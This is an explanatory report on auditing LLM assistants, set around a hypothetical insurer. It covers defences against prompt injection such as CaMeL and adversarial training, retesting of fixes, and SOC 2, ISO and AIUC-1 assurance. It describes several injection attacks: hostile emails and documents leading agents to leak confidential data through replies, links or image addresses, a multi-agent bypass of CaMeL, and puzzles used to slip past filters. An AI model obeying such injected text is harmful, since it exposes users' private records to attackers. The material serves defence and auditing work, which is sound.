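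The paper applies these patterns to ten imagined applications and judges each design's usefulness and security by argument alone. One is an email assistant that can search the user's mailbox and send replies. With a fixed plan, a hostile email cannot add a new action. But if the user has asked for a reply to that email, its text could still make the assistant look up confidential information and hide it in the reply. The paper therefore recommends combining patterns.

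For the insurer, map-reduce would work well for a narrow question such as "Which of these letters mention water damage?" A separate model could answer yes or no for each letter, so a hostile letter could corrupt only its own answer. Map-reduce would work much less well for an open request to summarise a dispute, because the summary has to carry text from the letters to the handler.

**CaMeL.** The best-known implementation is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It takes the code-then-execute pattern and adds rules about where data may go:

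1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
3. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a security policy. For instance, a policy might forbid sending private data to an address taken from an untrusted document.

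According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injections, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss of performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

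Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for this. Stronger models foresee more of these cases, which may explain why they lost less performance.

The same study measured security with a version of AgentDojo for several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any help, so on this test CaMeL made it less useful with no measurable gain in security. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune to stronger, adaptive attacks.

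Attacks can also get around CaMeL. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a third agent that sends messages. Each agent runs CaMeL correctly, but the summary arrives as part of the third agent's request, so that agent trusts it and also emails the data to the attacker. The repair, sending instructions and data through separate channels, stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. An auditor who finds several agents in a system should therefore trace what each one passes to the next.

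Isolation designs such as CaMeL fix the agent's program in advance, but the data it processes can still be false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click through web pages. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a fake cookie notice could still steer them down a branch of the plan that led to an attacker's site. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL's standard policies missed many attacks that falsified data without giving instructions. Stricter policies stopped these attacks, but complete policies are hard to write for a real company.

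The policies therefore need their own audit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that designers often relax such systems to keep them usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations closely. An auditor can ask for a list of every exception and who approved it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with static verification, which checks properties of a program before it runs.

### The case for training and filters

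Isolation makes an agent less useful on every task, including the great majority that nobody attacks. If training could make the model itself resist prompt injection, the agent could work without these restrictions. The evidence for this approach improved considerably in 2026.

The earlier method Meta-SecAlign taught a model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to an injected one, while a second term in the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identified a flaw in that second term: on attacked inputs, the original behaviour is to obey the attacker. They replaced it with a better target. An ideal model would respond to an attacked input exactly as the original model responds to the same input without the attack:

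P_ideal(answer | input with attack) = P_original(answer | input without attack)

The developers create the training attacks themselves, so they have both versions of each input and can calculate the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 candidates for each example. They then let an adaptive attacker make up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Their model showed no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks.

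The insurer cannot retrain its rented models, but it could run an open model trained this way or choose a provider whose models resist injection well. Neither option would guarantee protection against injection. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, some attack strategies worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, which suggests the participants had not run out of ideas.

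Filters are easier to add, since a company can put one in front of any model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares them to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on a website but do not repair it. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that a small filter model cannot solve but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. In one of Kroll's assessments, testers got past the content filter of an online pharmacy's retrieval platform and made the platform give inaccurate drug information.

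The NCSC's David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so he tells risk owners that no product can remove the risk and advises them to be wary of vendors who promise to "stop" it. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. SecPO's results are compatible with this view, because 8.8% after 800 attempts is a large improvement but would still be far too high for an agent that pays claims.

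The choice between design and training depends on the harm. A design that blocks an action keeps working however many emails the attacker sends, so the insurer should use this approach to protect medical records and payments. It does little to prevent false statements in answers, because the assistant's job is to turn what it reads into text. For that risk, the insurer has to rely on a model trained to resist attacks, sources that outsiders cannot edit, and handlers who check the policy before refusing a claim.

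### The retest

The last steps in OWASP's testing procedure are to calculate residual risk and retest the fixes. A retest can be too narrow to show that a fix works. Tagwercher's retest checks only whether the documented steps still produce the documented result. Tagwercher's advice includes scanning uploaded documents for suspicious phrases. A scanner that recognised the original PDF could pass this retest even if the attack still worked with a reworded PDF.

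The insurer's testers should resend the original email and variants of it by the same route as before, and also test the chat page directly. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that an attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time when placed in retrieved content. Pasting the hostile email into the chat box could therefore make a weak fix look strong. The testers should again confirm in the gateway's log that the email reached the prompt, because the attack would also fail if someone had deleted the email from the index.

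Suppose the insurer's developers block outside images but overlook the advice about links. The results might look like this:

| Test | October | Retest in November |
|---|---|---|
| Original email, 200 questions | 6 leaks | No leaks; five answers still contained an outside image address |
| Ten reworded emails, 50 questions each | Not tested | No leaks in 500 questions |
| Scripted answers with an image address, written 12 ways | 10 tried in one notation, all loaded | None loaded |
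| Scripted answer with an outside link | Not tested | The link opens if the handler clicks it, and the address can carry claim details |

The testers mark the finding "partly fixed". The page no longer sends data by itself, but a handler might still send it by clicking a link labelled "policy document". After the developers turn outside links into plain text, the testers can repeat the link test and change the status to "fixed". Even though the data can no longer leave by this route, the report should mention that the model still follows instructions in some hostile emails.

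The result would have been much weaker if the developers had only rewritten the system prompt. Even with no leaks in 200 questions, the true leak rate for that email could be as high as 1.5%, and an attacker could write a more effective one. The testers could justify marking the finding "partly fixed" at most.

Testers can decide whether a finding is fixed, but only the client can accept a risk. The record should state what remains, who accepted it, why, and when that person will look at it again. For the separate finding about misstated policies, it might read:

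> The assistant may misstate a policy after reading a hostile email. Handlers must check the wiki before refusing or paying a claim. Clara Vogel accepts the remaining risk until 31 March 2027, or until the assistant can approve payments, whichever comes first.

If she refuses to accept it, the insurer can stop the assistant from reading email and let it search only the wiki.

### When to reopen a finding

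A finding should be reopened after a change to anything its fix depends on. For example, a fix in the system prompt might fail the next time the provider updates the model, while a browser policy works the same way whichever model writes the answer.

| Change | Fix in the chat page | Fix in search permissions | Fix that relies on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or version, or fallback to another provider | Stays closed | Stays closed | Reopen |
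| New system prompt or sampling settings | Stays closed | Stays closed | Reopen |
| New document source | Stays closed | Reopen | Reopen |
| New page design, or another server allowed to supply images | Reopen | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| New tool that can fetch documents or send data | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |

The insurer can automate much of this. Its developers can run the scripted answers against the chat page before every release, which takes seconds and needs no model. The attack emails take longer and cost money, so the developers can run those after each change listed in the last column, and monthly in between in case a provider has updated a model without renaming it.

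## What certificates and assurance opinions add

The insurer cannot safely show its audit report to outsiders while the report contains attack emails that might still work. But an employer that buys accident cover for its staff may want proof that the insurer's assistant keeps their medical reports private. The employer cannot test the assistant and has little reason to take the insurer's word. For such readers, an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, can check a statement the insurer has made and sign an assurance opinion on it.

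The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines the parts of such an engagement in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013).

| Part | Meaning | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing examined | Management |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | A published list of security criteria |
| Evidence | The information behind the conclusion | Settings, tickets, logs, interviews, tests |
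| Practitioner | The person or firm that examines it | An accounting firm |
| Conclusion | A written opinion for the intended users | A signed report that the employer can read |

Like an assurance engagement, a penetration test has an independent examiner and evidence, but management makes no formal statement for the tester to check, and there are often no published criteria. ISAE 3000 does not class consulting work as assurance. A tester can report anything an attacker could use, including a fault nobody asked about, whereas an accountant's opinion covers only management's statement and may not mention a fault outside its terms.

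### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance by "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the controls operated effectively". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest the statement is wrong. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with an audit of a company's accounts and limited assurance with a review of them.

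Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. The insurer's testers could calculate an upper bound on an attack email's success rate, whereas an accountant uses professional judgement to decide when the risk is low enough. Sampling leaves some of that risk. If 5% of the insurer's access grants lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). Accountants therefore combine samples with other evidence.

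An accountant may also lack the skills to attack a retrieval platform, and so hire a tester as an outside expert. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using such experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December.

### SOC 2 Type I and Type II

A software vendor's customers most often request a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and a licensed accounting firm does the examination under American attestation standards, which follow much the same logic as ISAE 3000. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

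A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months. If the insurer introduced its rule on Monday about who may read the prompt log, the rule could support a Type I opinion as of Tuesday. For a Type II opinion, the auditor would check who had received access throughout the period.

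Auditors judge a company's controls partly against the company's own promises. In a report published by ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, the test is whether the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting the company's "service commitments and system requirements". A gateway vendor that never promised to delete prompts within 30 days could therefore keep them for a year and still receive a clean opinion.

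The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last refreshed the guidance in 2022. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that comments on a replacement are open until 15 January 2027. According to Fitzgerald (2026) of Secureframe, which sells compliance software, the draft adds criteria for data disposal and resilience testing and would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027. The draft puts AI risk mainly in the "points of focus", which help an auditor apply each criterion. A company does not have to satisfy every point of focus, so even under the new criteria a clean report would not prove that anyone had tested for prompt injection.

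The AICPA has also proposed changing how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This could matter as much to a buyer as the new security criteria, because the auditor's opinion doesn't cover a retrieval platform that is missing from the description.

### Management standards, control lists and AIUC-1

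| Scheme | What it could confirm at the insurer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Someone approved each sampled change to the gateway during the year | Whether a malformed host name gets past the login |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Provider keys have an owner and a replacement schedule | Whether a revoked key still works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Someone considered how a false answer could harm a claimant | How often the assistant gives one |
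| AI Controls Matrix | Every control belongs to a named party | Whether the control works |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Outside testers attacked the AI agent, and an accountant examined the company's controls | Faults in parts that neither of them examined |

The 2022 edition of **ISO/IEC 27001** covers an organisation's system for managing information security. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, assigns owners and corrects failures. It can leave out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission. A certification body checks all this, then returns every year of the certificate's three-year life. A buyer should check that the scope stated on the certificate includes the gateway and not just, for example, the head office.

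**ISO/IEC 42001.** This 2023 standard applies the same approach to AI. It requires a policy, defined roles, a risk assessment and an assessment of the effects on people. The insurer could meet all these requirements with an assistant that follows the instructions in one hostile email in ten, provided it had recorded the risk and decided how to treat it. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the competence of certification bodies' auditors and the time they spend on audits. Earlier certificates were issued without such a standard, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier is now accredited under it.

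The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas and assigns responsibilities to the cloud host, the model provider, the application's developer and others, which would help the insurer find a control that each party had left to another. But a company can complete the accompanying questionnaire itself, without an independent practitioner.

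**AIUC-1** is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents. It comes closest to an audit like the insurer's because it calls for outsiders to test an agent's resistance to attack, its harmful or invented answers and its tool calls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the company and the AICPA launched a joint certification in October 2026, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1. A buyer should ask for the test results, since a certificate does not show how many attacks the testers tried or whether they adapted them to the product. The insurer's assistant takes no actions, so a standard for agents would add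 less than a SOC 2 report that includes the retrieval platform.

### One control, checked three ways

Suppose the insurer tells the employer that its assistant shows handlers only the documents they are allowed to read. An auditor could check this control in three ways.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Reads the access policy and confirms that a manager approved it | Pass |
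| Sample of records | Selects 25 handlers who changed jobs and checks that the personnel system removed their old access within a day | Pass, 25 out of 25 |
| Technical test | Moves Ben's test account from injury to household claims, waits a day, and asks about the injury letter from that account | Fail: the answer contains PLOVER-8814 |

All 25 records are accurate, but they describe only the personnel system. The retrieval platform was still using the outdated permissions stored with each passage.

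Checking another 100 records would not help, because the auditor already has plenty of evidence about the personnel system and none about the index. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) from its appropriateness (its quality). A better check would export the list of readers stored with every passage and compare it with each handler's current permissions. It would cover the whole index instead of 25 people, and would have found the fault without anyone querying the assistant.

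The wording of the control also affects the result. If the insurer had claimed only that it "removes access within one day of a job change", the 25 records would support a clean opinion. The employer might still read that opinion as a promise about the assistant.

Technical tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss failures that ended before the testers arrived. If the insurer had repaired the index in September, testers in October would have seen the control work, even though handlers who changed jobs earlier in the year could have read injury files for months. A Type II auditor who examined failed index updates from the whole year could find this. The auditor could also check the records for whether an administrator gave a colleague temporary access to the prompt log in June, which an October test would not reveal. For a control that depends on people doing something regularly,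 a year of records is better evidence than two weeks of test attacks.

### What to ask a gateway vendor

The insurer might consider replacing its own gateway with a hosted service. One vendor, LLM Gateway, says on its website that it is "SOC 2 Type II compliant". The phrase is common but imprecise. arc42's *SOC 2* explains that a SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate. The auditor's opinion can also be qualified, meaning favourable except for stated problems, so the buyer needs the report itself, which LLM Gateway offers on request.

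| Question | In the announcement | What to look for in the report |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system boundary? | The gateway; security, availability and confidentiality | Whether it includes the admin interface, prompt logs and release process |
| What period does it cover? | "An extended observation period", without dates | The first and last day, and what has changed since |
| Were there exceptions? | None mentioned | Each failed test, the sample size and management's reply |
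| Who are the subcontractors? | Model providers are outside the report | Whether the auditor examined the cloud host and other suppliers |
| Who was the auditor? | An unnamed independent auditor | The firm's name, licence and latest peer review |

LLM Gateway's SOC 2 announcement also lists product features, including prompt-injection detection and the removal of personal data. It gives no evidence that the auditor tested how well these features work, though a reader could easily assume so. The company also publishes its core software as open source, and an insurer that ran its own copy should not expect the SOC 2 report to cover it.

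A Type II report may cover only a short period. One published by QuesTek Innovations (2025), an engineering software company, covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. If a company reviews its access lists every quarter, a three-month period may include only one review for the auditor to examine.

An auditor can find some control failures, called exceptions, and still give a clean opinion if the other controls are adequate. The details of an exception may matter more to one customer than to another. If one of 25 former employees kept an account for 40 days after leaving, a buyer should ask whether that person could read prompts or change where the gateway sent them.

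**Subcontractors.** A SOC 2 report can include a supplier's controls or "carve out" the supplier, which leaves those controls unexamined. LLM Gateway tells customers that it passes their requests to model providers, which have their own certifications and policies. It sells a setting that blocks any provider without, for example, a SOC 2 Type II report or a promise not to log prompts, and also blocks providers when this information is missing. That is a sensible default, but it depends on the accuracy of LLM Gateway's information about each provider, so the insurer should still read the contracts.

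SOC 2 reports also usually list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing former employees' accounts. The insurer should make someone responsible for each of these, because the auditor assumes that they are being carried out.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses the scope

The company under examination normally hires and pays the accountant. It also decides which services and optional SOC 2 categories to include. Penetration testers work under the same incentives, but accountants have professional rules on independence and can lose their licences for breaking them.

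Compliance software has made the relationship more complicated. Vendors of these tools help a company collect its evidence and often introduce it to an auditor. An auditor who gets most of its clients from one vendor could lose far more than a single fee by criticising one of that vendor's customers. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* identifies several other arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence or compliance with professional standards:

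- The vendor sells a package that includes the examination and sets the auditor's fee.
- The vendor imposes a deadline regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to the evidence.
- The contract forbids the auditor to disparage the vendor, which could stop it from telling a client about a problem.

A buyer can learn something from the vendor's advertising. The same article warns that promises such as a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reports that an accountant who endorses a third party's false claims can be liable for them.

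Other accountants inspect each enrolled firm's work once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a poor report could circulate for a long time before anyone checks the firm again. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a tougher approach that began in May 2026. Reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five reports from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. This is a good check because a copied report can look reasonable by itself.

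### The dispute over Delve

These concerns became public in March 2026, when the pseudonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the compliance start-up Delve of faking evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes the writer as a former client. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

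Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the reports with their opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It argues that reports resemble each other because companies adopt the same standard controls, and that Delve's pre-written policies and board minutes are only templates. Delve's chief executive later apologised to customers. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik admits that Delve "fell short" of its own standard as it grew, but blames the accusations on an attacker who bought the product under false pretences and stole company data.

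Delve is right that similar wording proves little, since two companies can reasonably adopt the same password rule. They are much less likely to have the same risks and test results, which is why the AICPA's reviewers compare those parts. The documents could be genuine even if they were stolen, as alleged. Delve announced that it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, stopping automation that interacted with audits, and giving customers direct contact with their auditors. These changes suggest that the earlier arrangements had weaknesses, though they do not prove that anyone faked a report.

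Delve's connection to LiteLLM is reasonably well sourced. TechInformed and DigitalToday both say TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certifications. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new ones with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* adds that LiteLLM was looking for independent auditors. DigitalToday reports that LiteLLM would choose its own auditor, which avoids some of the problems with referrals. None of this shows that LiteLLM's earlier reports were wrong.

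Attackers published the first malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, only days after the accusations appeared. A more rigorous auditor probably would not have prevented the attack. The attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM had not pinned to a specific version, and an auditor who sampled release approvals could have found every one in order.

LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that an independent auditor has completed the new examination, but gives neither the auditor's name nor the period covered. The insurer should ask whether that period includes the second attack, in October, when attackers published malicious version 1.107.0. According to Wang, LiteLLM had relaxed its release approvals that week. If the period includes that week, the auditor's treatment of it would be a good sign of how thorough the examination was. If the period ended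 earlier, the report provides no evidence about that week.

IANS warns that companies that rely on a faulty report could carry the legal liability themselves. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* points out that managers of US employee benefit plans keep their duty of care whatever a supplier's SOC 2 report concludes. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act similarly keeps financial companies, including insurers, fully responsible for their own obligations when they use outside technology suppliers. If an insurer's hosted gateway leaked customers' medical reports, the supplier's SOC 2 report might help the insurer show that it had chosen the supplier carefully, but the insurer would still have to answer to its regulator and its customers.
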